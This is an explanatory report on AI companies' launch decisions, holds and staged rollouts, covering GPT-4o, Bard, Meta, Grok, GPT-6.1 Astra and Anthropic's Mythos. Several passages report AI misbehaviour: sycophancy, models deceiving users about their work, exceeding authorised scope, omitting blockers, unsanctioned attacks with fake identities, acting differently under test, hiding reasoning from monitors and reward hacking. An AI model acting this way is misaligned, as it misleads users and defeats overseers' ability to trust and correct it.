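Criticism grew much stronger in November 2026, when the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, organised a public statement calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company". The signers accused Anthropic of warning about self-improving AI while racing to build it, The Next Web reported in *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (2026). The organisers cited the February decision as further evidence. The signers included the computer scientist Judea Pearl, the psychologist Steven Pinker and the physicist Max Tegmark. The Center counted more than 1,000 signatures within a week.

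Anthropic's argument depends on what would happen if it stopped, which is hard to predict. If its rivals carried on at the same speed, a pause would mostly reduce its own influence. But a pause by a leading company might also lead governments to act or make it easier for others to slow down. Every company in the race can make the same argument, and if they all accept it, none of them will stop. Anthropic can reply that admitting it wouldn't keep a promise is better than breaking it in a crisis. Even so, a must-meet criterion is supposed to bind a company when stopping would put it at a serious disadvantage, and Anthropic removed this one because that disadvantage had become too great.

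### The flattering version of GPT-4o

None of these thresholds covers ordinary bad behaviour. On April 25, 2025, OpenAI finished rolling out an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, which about 500 million people used each week. Users soon found that the model praised terrible ideas and agreed with almost anything, a fault known as sycophancy. OpenAI began withdrawing the update on April 28.

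OpenAI published a short explanation on April 29 and a much fuller one on May 2. In the first, the company said it had focused too much on short-term feedback. In the second, it acknowledged that besides flattering people, the model could validate their doubts, fuel their anger and encourage impulsive decisions.

According to the second account, the review included automated tests of the model's skill at mathematics, coding and conversation, as well as its personality and general usefulness. Internal experts also talked to it, in what OpenAI informally calls "vibe checks". Safety tests mainly covered direct harm from malicious users and bad answers on subjects such as suicide and health. OpenAI then ran an A/B test, giving the new version to a small number of users and comparing their reactions with those of people using the old one.

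The automated results generally looked good, and users in the A/B test seemed to like the new version. Some expert testers felt its behaviour was slightly "off", but according to OpenAI they were more concerned about its tone and style and didn't explicitly report sycophancy. OpenAI had no test for sycophancy in its launch process, although its staff had been discussing the risk for some time. Its researchers were also studying emotional reliance on chatbots, but that work was not yet part of launch reviews.

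OpenAI had to choose between favourable numbers and a few people's unease. It launched because of the positive signals from users, and later called the decision "the wrong call".

The New York Times gave a more critical account in November 2025. It reported that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had found the new version too eager to validate users and keep conversations going, and that staff had set up an internal channel to discuss the sycophancy. In the A/B test, users of that version had been more likely to return each day. If this is right, the testers identified the fault more clearly than OpenAI's own account suggests, and the company still gave more weight to the usage figures.

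The user data was also weaker evidence than it looked. Among other changes, the update added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believed that the combined changes had weakened the main signal that kept sycophancy in check. It then judged the update partly by the same kind of ratings. People tend to like agreement, so a model that had learned to flatter them would score well. The testers' doubts were the only evidence that didn't depend on whether users felt pleased.

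In its second account, OpenAI promised to treat hallucination (making up facts), deception, reliability and personality as "blocking concerns" in its safety reviews. It would block launches over these problems even when it could not measure them precisely and A/B tests looked good. On paper, these problems would become close to automatic grounds for stopping a launch, instead of factors weighed against others.

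### Whether OpenAI kept the promise

OpenAI later built the missing tests. The GPT-5 system card, published in August 2025, lists a sycophancy score of 0.052 for the main version of the model, down from 0.145 for GPT-4o. In October, OpenAI announced that it would add emotional reliance and mental health emergencies to its standard safety tests for future releases. GPT-6 Astra's card includes tests of emotional reliance for users under 18, and Astra did better than GPT-5.6 Sol on all six tests for that age group.

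OpenAI is willing to hold back a model, as it did with GPT-6.1 Astra. But it hasn't published a pass mark for its sycophancy or personality tests, and the public doesn't know whether either test has ever stopped a launch.

Worse test results don't automatically stop a release. GPT-6 Sol, a cheaper relative of Astra released the same month, scored 53.2 on a test of health conversations, down from 57.0 for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI linked the drop to answers that were about 45% shorter and so covered fewer of the details graders looked for. GPT-6 Sol also made substantially fewer factual errors than its predecessor and misrepresented its coding work far less often. Releasing it may well have been sensible, but OpenAI accepted a loss in one area for gains in others.

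Commercial pressure continued. When GPT-5 replaced GPT-4o in August 2025, many users complained that they missed the older model, and OpenAI restored it for paying customers within days. In October, according to The New York Times, the head of ChatGPT told staff that the company faced its greatest competitive pressure yet and set a goal of raising daily use by 5% by the end of the year. These events show that user preferences, which had outweighed the testers' concerns in April, still mattered a great deal, though neither event proves that OpenAI ignored a blocking concern.

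OpenAI seems to have kept the part of its promise that outsiders can check, since it now measures several of the faults it had missed. Its promise to block launches remains largely unverified and doesn't appear in the Preparedness Framework, which OpenAI had last revised ten days before the GPT-4o update.

### Which hazards have a hard rule

OpenAI's rules are among the most detailed, and they treat different hazards very differently.

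| Hazard | What OpenAI has published | Role on paper |
|---|---|---|
| Biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks | Sufficient safeguards before release at High, and during development at Critical | Must-meet, with judgement about what is sufficient |
| AI self-improvement | Security controls at High; a halt at Critical until OpenAI specifies safeguards | Must-meet, mainly before release |
| Nuclear and radiological weapons | Stronger safeguards in consultation with the US government, but no capability threshold | Weighed |
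| Undermining safeguards | For High and Critical models, a safety argument that holds up despite this ability | Part of a must-meet rule for another hazard |
| Sycophancy, hallucination, deception, unreliability | A 2025 promise to treat them as blocking, but no general pass mark | Weighed, despite the promise |
| Self-harm, emotional reliance | Tests before release, but no general pass mark | Weighed |

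Until 2025, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework included a persuasion category, with a Critical level for a model that could persuade almost anyone to act on a belief that went against their own interests. OpenAI dropped the category, arguing that many of the problems needed society-wide solutions. Zvi Mowshowitz objected in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0* that this did not excuse the company from dealing with its own part of the problem. He also put the argument to o3, one of OpenAI's own models, which called it "logically coherent but strategically unconvincing" and recommended restoring persuasion at least as a subject for research.

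OpenAI (2026) has since addressed this hazard again in its Frontier Governance Framework, which covers the assessment and reduction of harmful manipulation and loss of control. OpenAI's legal compliance therefore covers a model's power to manipulate people, but the policy that governs its launches has no High or Critical level for this risk.

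## Launches made over warnings and launches held back

Written rules don't settle what a company will do when its own reviewers object close to the launch date. Only a handful of such cases have become public. In some, companies launched despite warnings, as Microsoft did with Bing and OpenAI did with the flattering version of GPT-4o. In fewer cases, most of them more recent, companies held a model back.

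### Google's Bard

Google announced its chatbot Bard on February 6, 2023, about ten weeks after OpenAI launched ChatGPT, and promised to open it to the public within weeks. A promotional clip showed Bard making a mistake about the James Webb Space Telescope, and Alphabet, Google's parent company, lost about $100 billion in market value in a day.

In April 2023 Bloomberg reported that Google employees who tried Bard before its release were alarmed. The report drew on internal documents and interviews with 18 current and former staff. One tester called Bard "a pathological liar". Another wrote that its advice on landing a plane would regularly lead to a crash, and a third wrote that its answers about scuba diving would probably cause serious injury or death. That February, an employee posted a message asking Google not to launch Bard, and nearly 7,000 colleagues viewed it.

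In March, members of Google's responsible innovation team submitted a risk assessment saying that Bard was not ready. According to Bloomberg, the team's leader, Jen Gennai, overruled it. In an account published earlier in April, The New York Times reported that two reviewers had recommended blocking the release, and that Gennai removed that recommendation from the document and played down the risks. Google opened Bard to people on a waiting list in the US and the UK on March 21.

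Gennai disputed these accounts. She told the Times that she had corrected inaccurate assumptions and added further risks to the document. She told Bloomberg that the decision was not hers alone, and that she had passed the analysis to senior leaders in product, research and business, who approved a limited experimental launch with more training, stronger guardrails and disclaimers.

Even by Google's account, the reviewers could not veto the launch. Gennai told the Times that because Bard was an experiment, reviewers were not supposed to say whether it should go ahead. Two years later, Google also cited experimental status to explain why Gemini 2.5 Pro had no model card. The reviewers also delivered their assessment of Bard only after Google had publicly promised it.

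Bloomberg also reported that Google scored products at the time on their readiness in several areas. Gennai told colleagues that child safety still had to reach 100%. Google could lower the standard for fairness, its term for avoiding bias, when it was in a hurry, and a score of 80 or 85 might be enough to launch.

Google extended Bard to about 180 countries that May, and there is no public record of anyone crashing a plane or drowning after following its advice. The testers were right that Bard gave dangerous answers, but the executives may also have been right that few people would act on them, especially with a disclaimer on the page. The lack of reported harm doesn't settle whether the decision to launch was sound, since Google could not have known in advance how people would use Bard.

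### Meta's AI companions

According to internal messages, Meta's chief executive rejected some of what safety staff wanted. The messages became public in January 2026 as exhibits in the New Mexico attorney general's child safety lawsuit against the company, and Reuters reported on them.

Meta received internal warnings in early 2024, when it was releasing chatbots that could act as companions. Ravi Sinha, its head of child safety policy, wrote in January that letting adults create romantic characters who were under 18 was neither advisable nor defensible. Antigone Davis, the global head of safety, agreed. Nick Clegg, then head of global policy, worried that sexual conversations could become the main thing teenagers used the companions for.

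Mark Zuckerberg accepted part of this advice. According to a message from February 2024, he wanted to block explicit conversations with younger teenagers and stop adults from using underage characters for romance. But he also asked for less restrictive rules than his staff had proposed, according to notes of a meeting that month. In March, an employee wrote that colleagues had "pushed hard" for controls that would let parents switch the chatbots off, but that leaders of the AI group had refused, citing Zuckerberg's decision.

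Meta replied that New Mexico was cherry-picking documents, and that even these showed Zuckerberg telling staff to keep explicit chatbots away from younger users. Meta has a point, because the state's lawyers chose the exhibits, but its reply doesn't contradict the message about parental controls. Zuckerberg seems to have weighed each safety proposal separately, accepting some and rejecting others.

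In August 2025, Reuters published parts of an internal Meta rulebook of more than 200 pages on what the company's chatbots could say. The rulebook allowed chatbots to hold romantic or sensual conversations with children. Meta's legal, public policy and engineering staff had approved it, as had its chief ethicist. Meta confirmed that the document was genuine but called the passages about children erroneous and inconsistent with its policies. It removed them after Reuters asked about them.

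In this second case, nobody seems to have overruled the reviewers, since they approved the text themselves. More signatures on a launch form would not have helped unless one of the signers had read the examples and objected.

The Wall Street Journal had reported in April 2025 that Meta's chatbots would engage in sexual role-play with accounts registered to minors. After the rulebook became public, US senators demanded answers, and the Federal Trade Commission opened an inquiry into companion chatbots from Meta and six other companies. In October Meta announced parental controls for its AI characters, and in January 2026 it said it would suspend teenagers' access to them until a new version was ready. The planned parental controls were a form of what staff had asked for nearly two years earlier.

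### Grok's image editing

In late December 2025, xAI made it easy for people on X to edit any posted picture with Grok. Users quickly began asking it to undress women, and sometimes children, in photographs, and Grok posted the results publicly. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated from a sample that Grok had produced about three million sexualised images in 11 days, including some 23,000 that appeared to show children.

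When xAI released an image and video generator with a "spicy" setting in August 2025, consumer groups asked regulators to investigate. The Midas Project, a watchdog organisation, said it had warned at the time that the generator was close to being a tool for making fake nudes. The Washington Post reported in February 2026 that safety staff at X had also repeatedly warned managers that the company's AI tools could let users make illegal sexual images.

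The Post's report and others suggest that xAI had very few people who could have stopped the feature. The Post reported that xAI's AI safety team had two or three people for most of 2025. A former employee told The Verge that safety at xAI was "a dead org". CNN reported in January that three employees who worked on safety, including the head of product safety, had announced their departures in the weeks before the scandal. According to CNN's source, Musk had complained to staff at a meeting about the restrictions on Grok's image generator.

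These accounts come mostly from unnamed people, some of whom had left the company unhappy, but xAI's own actions are consistent with them. It restricted image generation on X to paying users on January 9, but didn't say until January 14 that it would stop everyone from editing pictures of real people into revealing clothing. Since xAI could add this block in about three weeks under pressure, it could probably have added it before launch.

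By then Indonesia and Malaysia had temporarily blocked Grok, and regulators in the UK and California had opened investigations. The Philippines also blocked Grok for a time in mid-January, and the European Commission opened an investigation later that month. On January 6, during the scandal, xAI announced that it had raised $20 billion. Its investors were either less concerned or had already committed the money.

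No account has emerged of a meeting where someone at xAI considered the editing feature's risks and approved it. Google executives overruled a risk assessment of Bard, but if xAI did one for the editing feature, it hasn't been made public. Safety appears to have been an afterthought in xAI's launch.

### OpenAI holds back GPT-6.1 Astra

The best-documented case of a launch held back came in September 2026, 25 days after the launch of GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI had planned to release the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, in ChatGPT and its coding agent Codex in October. On September 28, The Wall Street Journal reported that researchers had raised concerns during internal testing and that the company would not release the model. According to Zeff (2026), in *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns*, the new model was better than earlier ones at writing and at finishing difficult tasks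 without help. But Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it was worse than its predecessor in two ways.

GPT-6.1 Astra sometimes deceived users about what it had or hadn't done. It also exceeded its authority, which OpenAI calls a problem of "scope authorization". It continued with tasks without asking permission, and sometimes used outside tools and services even when this might be unsafe.

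Overstepping and false reporting each make the other more dangerous. A user who knows that a model has overstepped can undo the damage and give clearer instructions, but a user who gets a false account may not know there is anything to undo. Fazl Barez, an AI governance researcher at Oxford, made a similar point in Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to news that Open AI has halted roll out*, adding that such flaws could pose serious risks if a model had access to people's data and accounts.

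Jain said in a statement that the model "didn't quite meet the bar", which sounds like a must-meet criterion. But Associated Press' *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (2026) also paraphrased the company as needing to balance the model's greater persistence against unauthorised behaviour, which sounds more like weighing. OpenAI could have done both by weighing the two to decide where to set the bar.

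News organisations disagreed about whether OpenAI had delayed the model or cancelled it. The Journal described OpenAI as "scrapping" the release, as did Moon's *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior* (2026), which cited The New York Times. The Associated Press called it a delay, and Euronews' *OpenAI postpones release of latest AI model over security concerns* (2026) used similar language. The difference matters because a company gives up much less by postponing a product than by abandoning it.

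*Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call* (Jackson, 2026) reports that OpenAI dropped Astra 6.1 but said it would keep using the same underlying model to build later versions. In Cooper's terms, OpenAI killed the release and recycled the project. The next Astra model, GPT-6.2, went on sale on November 17, so OpenAI's customers waited between two and a half and seven weeks longer for an upgrade than they would have if Astra 6.1 had launched in October as planned.

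OpenAI also kept selling a smaller model from the same generation, GPT-6.1 Sol, which *GPT‑6.2 Astra and GPT‑6.2 Sol* (Willison, 2026) lists at the same price as the Sol models before and after it. The hold therefore covered the most capable model in the 6.1 series, not the whole series.

News of the hold came the day before OpenAI's annual developer conference, which was awkward because a company would normally want to show a new flagship there. Jackson noted that some users were promising to switch to Anthropic. The timing was also convenient, because technology executives were due to meet President Trump the next day and the industry was under pressure over AI agents that had broken into outside systems. Jackson expected people to call the hold a publicity stunt but was not persuaded that it was one, partly because investors had been reacting badly to talk of unsafe models.

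OpenAI kept selling GPT-6 Astra while it held back GPT-6.1 Astra. OpenAI's *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra* described the model as better than GPT-5.6 Sol at staying within its authorised scope. But on the day of the hold, the UK's AI Security Institute published a report, which Jackson quotes, finding that GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned attacks in simulations at a higher rate than earlier OpenAI models. It invented identities to deceive software developers and posted comments from fake accounts disputing accurate security reviews. The model often seemed to know that it was in a simulation, so it could behave differently in real use. Even if it did no worse than its predecessor, it could still be unsafe, because the predecessor might have had the same fault.

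### What GPT-6.2 Astra did better and worse

OpenAI's next Astra release, seven weeks later, showed improvement on one of the same two faults, the one concerning authority. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* reported that the new models took fewer improper actions than GPT-6 Astra in simulated workplace tasks.

They did worse on two honesty tests. When something blocked their work, such as a missing file, they were more likely than GPT-6 Astra to leave this out of their reports to the user. OpenAI calls this "blocker deception" and discusses it in the system card. The company added instructions in Codex that substantially reduce these omissions. Developers who build their own products on the models would presumably have to write similar instructions.

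OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra partly because it was less honest than its predecessor about its own actions, then released GPT-6.2 Astra, which was also less honest about its actions in at least two tests. This doesn't prove that OpenAI lowered its standard. GPT-6.2 Astra's omissions may have been rarer or less serious than GPT-6.1 Astra's false reports, and failing to mention a missing file is less alarming than claiming to have done work that never happened. The instructions in Codex also gave OpenAI a partial remedy. But OpenAI hasn't published a pass mark for this kind of honesty, so outsiders can't tell whether GPT-6.2 Astra met a fixed standard or whether its other improvements outweighed the fault.

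Barez had warned in comments on the September hold that training a model to do better on the tests that revealed a problem may not remove the cause. To show that the improvement is real, OpenAI would need evidence from situations it had not used to train or repair the model. The better results on workplace tasks are encouraging, but they also come from simulations.

### Anthropic pauses general releases

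On November 30, 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, disclosed a broader hold in an essay calling for laws to slow the most advanced AI development. He wrote that Anthropic had recently paused "the general release of new frontier models" until it could improve its misuse classifiers, the filters that detect attempts to use a model for harm. The company had found that the classifiers fell below the standard that more capable models require.

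CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026) reproduces the passage, which describes a narrower pause than some headlines suggested. The pause covers the release of new frontier models to ordinary customers. It leaves existing products on sale and doesn't rule out giving a new model to a few selected users, as Anthropic did with Claude Mythos Preview earlier in the year. Amodei wrote that the pause had delayed "some model launches" but did not identify the models. The pause has a condition for ending but no end date.

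Several reports confused this pause with a separate delay of at least six weeks in training Anthropic's next model. CyberScoop's opening, for example, describes the six weeks as a delay to the public release. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, distinguishes the two decisions, and Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, at least describes the release pause as a separate measure. The mistake affects how the public would judge Anthropic, because a reader who believed the launches were six weeks late would expect them in January and might wrongly credit the company with setting that deadline or accuse it of missing it.

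Anthropic's pause seems to have been voluntary. Nine months earlier, the company had dropped its promise to stop when safeguards fell behind. A board member said at the time that it no longer wanted to tie itself "to the mast", according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. Defenders of that change can now point out that Anthropic paused anyway. Critics can reply that it can also resume whenever it chooses, and that nobody outside the company knows how good the classifiers must become first.

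Anthropic's shares rose roughly 7% when trading opened after it announced the hold, less than two weeks after their Nasdaq debut, according to *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026). Other news may have contributed. The essay announcing the hold also said that Anthropic was moving more than 100 additional employees to safety and security work, and rumours had circulated over the weekend that its models had made a breakthrough in defeating encryption.

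In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) describes a "Race to the Top", in which recruits, customers and journalists reward a company for responsible behaviour and its rivals then copy it. If so, a rising share price is part of the reward and no sign of bad faith. Amodei also writes that Anthropic has often given up revenue or much of its lead for the sake of its mission. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thinks Anthropic sometimes makes sacrifices to do the right thing, sometimes doesn't, and is sometimes forced to act by outside pressure that is hard to see.

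### Staff who doubt that new models can be released

Six days before Amodei's essay, Axios published *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026), which reported that many employees at Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believed their companies' unreleased models could be made safe enough for the public. More than two dozen people familiar with the internal debates told Axios that the models were far more powerful than anything on sale and had been difficult or impossible to contain in some internal tests.

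The sources gave two main reasons. Reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for succeeding at tasks, also teaches it to cheat when cheating scores well. And the most advanced models had begun to hide their reasoning or write misleading versions of it, so the people monitoring them could no longer rely on what they read. Some insiders thought these problems could be solved, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models. Another option under discussion was to keep the strongest models inside the companies and sell only products built with them.

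Several sources feared that executives would choose profit over safety. OpenAI replied that it had adopted new requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic's spokesperson said the company might hold back a launch even to its own disadvantage, but argued that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe." That argument is a good one, since OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face while they were still internal, before any launch.

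Two dozen is a large number of sources for a news story, but Anthropic and OpenAI have thousands of employees, and those who agreed to talk were probably more worried than their colleagues. The story doesn't describe a particular model that reviewers tried to block, so it is evidence of a dispute about future launches rather than of a decision to launch. If the companies go ahead with those launches, however, it will be harder for them to say that nobody warned them.

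### How to read the record

The cases differ in an important respect besides their outcomes, which is how the public learned of them.

| Case | Who objected | Who decided | Known consequences for the company | How the public found out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bard, 2023 | Reviewers and staff testers | Senior leaders, by Google's account | Bad publicity | Leaks to newspapers |
| Meta's companions, 2024 | Child safety and policy staff | Mark Zuckerberg, according to staff messages | Inquiries; suspension of teenagers' access | A leaked rulebook and court exhibits |
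| Grok's image editing, 2025 | Safety staff at X and outside groups | Unknown | Investigations; temporary bans in three countries | The images themselves |
| GPT-6.1 Astra, 2026 | OpenAI researchers | OpenAI, which named no individual | A new flagship some weeks late | An interview with its head of safety systems |
| Anthropic's new models, 2026 | Unknown | Anthropic, which named no individual | Postponed launches it did not name | An essay by its chief executive |

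The warnings that companies overrode became public against the companies' wishes, while executives and senior staff themselves explained the launches they held back. Neither group of cases is a fair sample, so counting the known cases can overstate or understate how often companies override warnings.

Suppose reviewers at one company object to 40 launches. Executives hold back 30 and overrule the reviewers on the other ten. Four of those ten cause scandals, and the press reports one of the 30 holds. The public sees four overrides and one hold, and concludes that executives overrule the reviewers 80% of the time, although the real rate is 25%.

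A company that publicizes its holds can create the opposite impression. If executives overrule 30 objections, of which two leak, and hold back ten launches, all of which they announce, reviewers appear to be overruled 17% of the time (2 of 12 known cases) when the true figure is 75% (30 of 40). Counting the known cases is therefore a poor way to estimate how often warnings succeed, even at a single company.

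Companies sometimes hold back a product without the public knowing. By 2020, Google researchers had built a chatbot called Meena and wanted to let the public use it. According to a 2023 article in The Wall Street Journal, executives refused because it didn't meet the company's standards for safety and fairness. Two of the researchers, Daniel De Freitas and Noam Shazeer, left in 2021 and founded Character.AI, which released its own chatbots. The internal argument became widely known only after ChatGPT had made Google look slow.

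Google's refusal was expensive. In 2024 it reportedly paid Character.AI $2.7 billion in a deal that licensed the start-up's technology and brought the two founders back. The refusal also didn't keep such products away from the public, and families have since sued Character.AI over harm to teenagers. Holding back a launch protects people only from one company's version of a product. That protection may matter a great deal if no rival can match the model, but much less if two employees can rebuild it elsewhere.

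Companies may have held back more launches in 2026, or they may simply have begun to talk about it. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) suggested that when OpenAI slowed work on Astra in August, it might have been the first public case of a leading laboratory slowing a model specifically over cybersecurity. Companies had delayed models before for other safety reasons. In July 2025 OpenAI postponed a model whose weights anyone would be able to download, saying it needed more safety tests, and released it 25 days later.

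Companies can also gain from holding a model back. Anthropic's essay presented its voluntary measures as a way to show that it believed in the laws it was proposing, so the pause supported a political argument as well as a safety aim. A company may also find it flattering to have built something too powerful to sell. A hold made for selfish reasons still keeps an unsafe model off the market. But a company that holds models back only when it expects praise may stop when investors or customers lose patience.

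The record is weakest on who could have forced a hold. Researchers at OpenAI raised concerns about GPT-6.1 Astra, and the company agreed with them. Anthropic's chief executive announced and defended the pause there. There is no evidence in either case that company leaders wanted to launch and a reviewer stopped them. Such agreement shows that safety can outweigh an October launch date, but not what would happen if the chief executive disagreed.

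In the two cases with a documented disagreement between reviewers and executives, Bard and Meta's companions, the executives got their way on at least part of what was in dispute. These cases are weaker evidence that reviewers lack a veto than they appear, because they share the rest of the record's bias towards disputes that reviewers lost. Reviewers who lose have a reason to talk to a journalist or keep their emails for a court, but neither side is likely to publicise a dispute that the reviewers won.

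## Staged rollouts and withdrawal after launch

A company that doubts a model is ready can hold it back or stage the rollout, releasing the model to a few people first and widening access as evidence comes in. Each expansion is then a separate launch decision, which a gatekeeper could refuse. If the company widens access on a fixed timetable regardless of what early users report, the stages only delay the full launch.

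### How a rollout widens

A careful company sets the conditions for each stage before the stage begins, as OpenAI does with the warning scores for its capability tests. The following example of a plan for a chatbot uses invented numbers.

| Stage | Who gets the model | Widen if | Stop if |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selected testers | 200 people who have agreed to report faults | Two weeks pass without a serious fault | A tester gets dangerous help from the model |
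| Vetted customers | 50 organisations whose identity and purpose staff have checked | Filters catch at least 99.9% of the attacks that red-teamers try | An outsider gains access |
| Small share of traffic | A random 1% of ordinary users | After a month, serious complaints are no more common than with the old version | Complaints about self-harm or false reports exceed a set rate |
| General release | Everyone | No further stage | Any of the earlier stop conditions occurs |

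A company has to monitor whatever its conditions for stopping a rollout depend on. For example, a promise to stop if the model lies more often about finishing its work is useless unless someone checks a sample of its reports against the work.

A company can release a model to a random 1% of users before releasing it to everyone. That 1% includes about the same proportion of children, lonely people and criminals as the whole, so their experience is a fair guide to what will happen at full scale. Vetted customers are a weaker guide because they differ from the public. A bank's security team, for example, is a safe choice for early access because it is unlikely to attack anyone, but for the same reason its good behaviour is poor evidence of what the public will do. A company can also restrict capabilities instead of users, giving everyone the model at once but blocking requests on dangerous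 subjects until its safeguards improve.

Some rollout stages have nothing to do with safety, so a gradual launch is not by itself a sign of caution. When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it planned to include the model in subscriptions for two weeks and then charge extra for it until the company had enough computing capacity.

### How large the first stage should be

Suppose a fault appears once in 100,000 conversations. The chance of seeing it at least once in *n* conversations is

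1 − (1 − 1/100,000)ⁿ

If a fault occurs in an average of one in 100,000 conversations, the chance that it appears at least once in a trial of 10,000 conversations is about 10%, so the trial will probably miss it. With a million conversations, the chance rises above 99.99%. If the product handles 100 million conversations a day after general release, the fault will occur about 1,000 times daily, even if the company ran an honest trial and saw nothing wrong.

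The first stage needs about 300,000 conversations, or 0.3% of one day's traffic, for a 95% chance of seeing this fault. For the same chance of seeing a fault that occurs once in 10 million conversations, it needs 30 million. The company could collect those by giving the new version to 30% of users for a day or to 1% for a month. The longer rollout is safer because staff have more time to notice a problem and stop the rollout before many people encounter it.

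These figures assume that somebody recognises the fault whenever it occurs. If users report only one case in 50, the trial for the first fault must grow from 300,000 conversations to 15 million. Faults are also hard to detect when the complaints they cause resemble ordinary ones. If one conversation in 1,000 normally ends in a complaint, and the new version raises that rate by a tenth, the company needs about 1.6 million conversations with each version for an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

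A larger first stage also does more harm if the fault is there. On average, 300,000 conversations will contain three cases of the first fault. Finding the fault is worth three rude answers. But if a fault could kill someone, no first stage is small enough, and the company has to find it in tests or block the capability that causes it.

Some harms go undetected even in a very large trial. Emotional dependence on a chatbot may take months to develop, so a two-week trial with ten million users could miss it. Other harms go unreported because the people who could report them don't know about them or don't want to disclose them. A programmer may not discover for a year that a model's code was insecure, and a criminal who gets past a filter won't tell the company. Monitoring may also detect irreversible harms too late for withdrawal to help, for example after a model has already helped someone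 make a weapon.

### GPT-2 in 2019

In 2019, OpenAI released increasingly capable versions of GPT-2, a model that could continue a passage of text. In February it announced the model but published only a small version, with 124 million parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), because it feared that people would use the full version for fake news, impersonation and spam. It published larger versions in May and August, and the full version, with 1.5 billion parameters, in November. By then, OpenAI said, it had seen no strong evidence of misuse.

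That August, two computer science graduates published their own copy of the full-size model, so holding back the original protected people for only part of the nine months. Little harm followed. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Claude Mythos*, calls GPT-2 harmless in hindsight but thinks the concern was reasonable when OpenAI didn't know what effects generating text on demand would have. The early stages were weaker evidence of safety than they seemed, because a lack of misuse of a small model doesn't show that a much better one is safe.

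### From Mythos Preview to Fable 5

Anthropic's release of its Mythos models in 2026 is a fuller example, because the company changed the users, the capabilities and the safeguards in turn. On April 7 it announced Claude Mythos Preview, which was unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws, and said it didn't plan to make the model generally available. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the company gave access to 11 partner organisations, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, and to more than 40 others that build or maintain critical software.

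The partners could use the model only for defensive security work. Anthropic offered up to $100 million in free use, after which partners would pay, and it promised to report publicly within 90 days on what it had learned. It hoped to offer equally capable models to everyone once it had safeguards that could block the most dangerous outputs, and it planned to try new safeguards first on a less dangerous model from its Opus series. Anthropic stated in the model's system card that its Responsible Scaling Policy hadn't required it to limit the release, so its written rules would have allowed a riskier launch.

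Bloomberg reported that a few members of a private online chat group got around the restriction and used the model on the day of the announcement. One of them worked for an Anthropic contractor, and the group guessed where the model was located from information about the company's past practices. They reportedly didn't use it for attacks. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *A group of users leaked Anthropic's AI model Mythos by reportedly guessing*, quotes the security executive David Lindner, who thought thousands of people at the partner companies probably had access and that a leak was "bound to happen". Even when a release is limited to vetted users, one careless user can let outsiders in. If each of 3,000 people had a one-in-1,000 chance of doing so, the chance of at least one leak would be 95%.

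On May 22, Anthropic reported that it and about 50 partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws. The main lesson was that people couldn't repair flaws as fast as the model found them. Maintainers of open-source software had patched only 75 of the 530 serious flaws that Anthropic had reported to them, and some had asked Anthropic to slow down. The company pointed out that many of the reports were recent and that it was probably undercounting the patches.

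The security expert Bruce Schneier was suspicious of the results. In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* (2026), he objected that almost none of the flaws had been patched and that Anthropic expected people to trust it without the details. Anthropic had a good reason to withhold them, since attackers can exploit a published flaw that nobody has fixed. But the secrecy meant that outsiders couldn't check much of the evidence from the first stage before the company moved to the next.

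On June 2 Anthropic extended access to about 150 more organisations in over 15 countries, including suppliers of power, water and healthcare. Each first had to meet security standards, according to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026). Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) reported that organisations had spent two months lobbying for a place, and described a similar system of vetted access at OpenAI. Choosing who can defend themselves first gives an AI company considerable power over other businesses, and small firms without contacts at the company may be the last to get help.

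A week later, on June 9, Anthropic released one new model in two forms. Claude Mythos 5, for the existing partners, had its cybersecurity safeguards lifted. Claude Fable 5, for everyone, had extra misuse classifiers. When a classifier detected a request about hacking, biology or chemistry, the older Claude Opus 4.8 answered instead, and the user was told. Anthropic said this happened in fewer than 5% of sessions. It also required all traffic on both models to be stored for 30 days, so that it could look for attacks spread over many requests, and promised not to train on the data.

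The timing is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's earlier statements. On May 22 it wrote that no company, including itself, had strong enough safeguards for such a model, and on June 2 it wrote that it had not yet developed them. On June 9 it called its safeguards robust enough for general release. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) also noted the short time between the original warning and the public launch.

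The change was probably less sudden than these dates suggest. Anthropic had worked on the safeguards for months and, in the month before the launch, doubled the number of researchers and engineers on the problem. On June 2 it had said the difficulty was making safeguards both strong and precise. Fable 5's safeguards were strong partly because they were imprecise, blocking nearly all questions about biology, including harmless ones. Anthropic openly chose to give up some usefulness rather than delay the launch. But it published no pass mark for its general release condition, so outsiders can't tell whether Fable 5 met the original standard or a lower one.

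Most of the evidence about the safeguards came from red-teaming, because the Glasswing partners had no reason to attack them. Testers in an external bug bounty, which pays people for finding faults, spent more than 1,000 hours without finding a universal jailbreak (one that unlocks a wide range of harmful behaviour). The UK's AI Security Institute had made progress towards one in a brief first test. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the two models also identified risks that the wider launch created. A misaligned model could interfere with the research or decisions of other AI developers and governments that used it, but had little chance to do so while only the partners had access.

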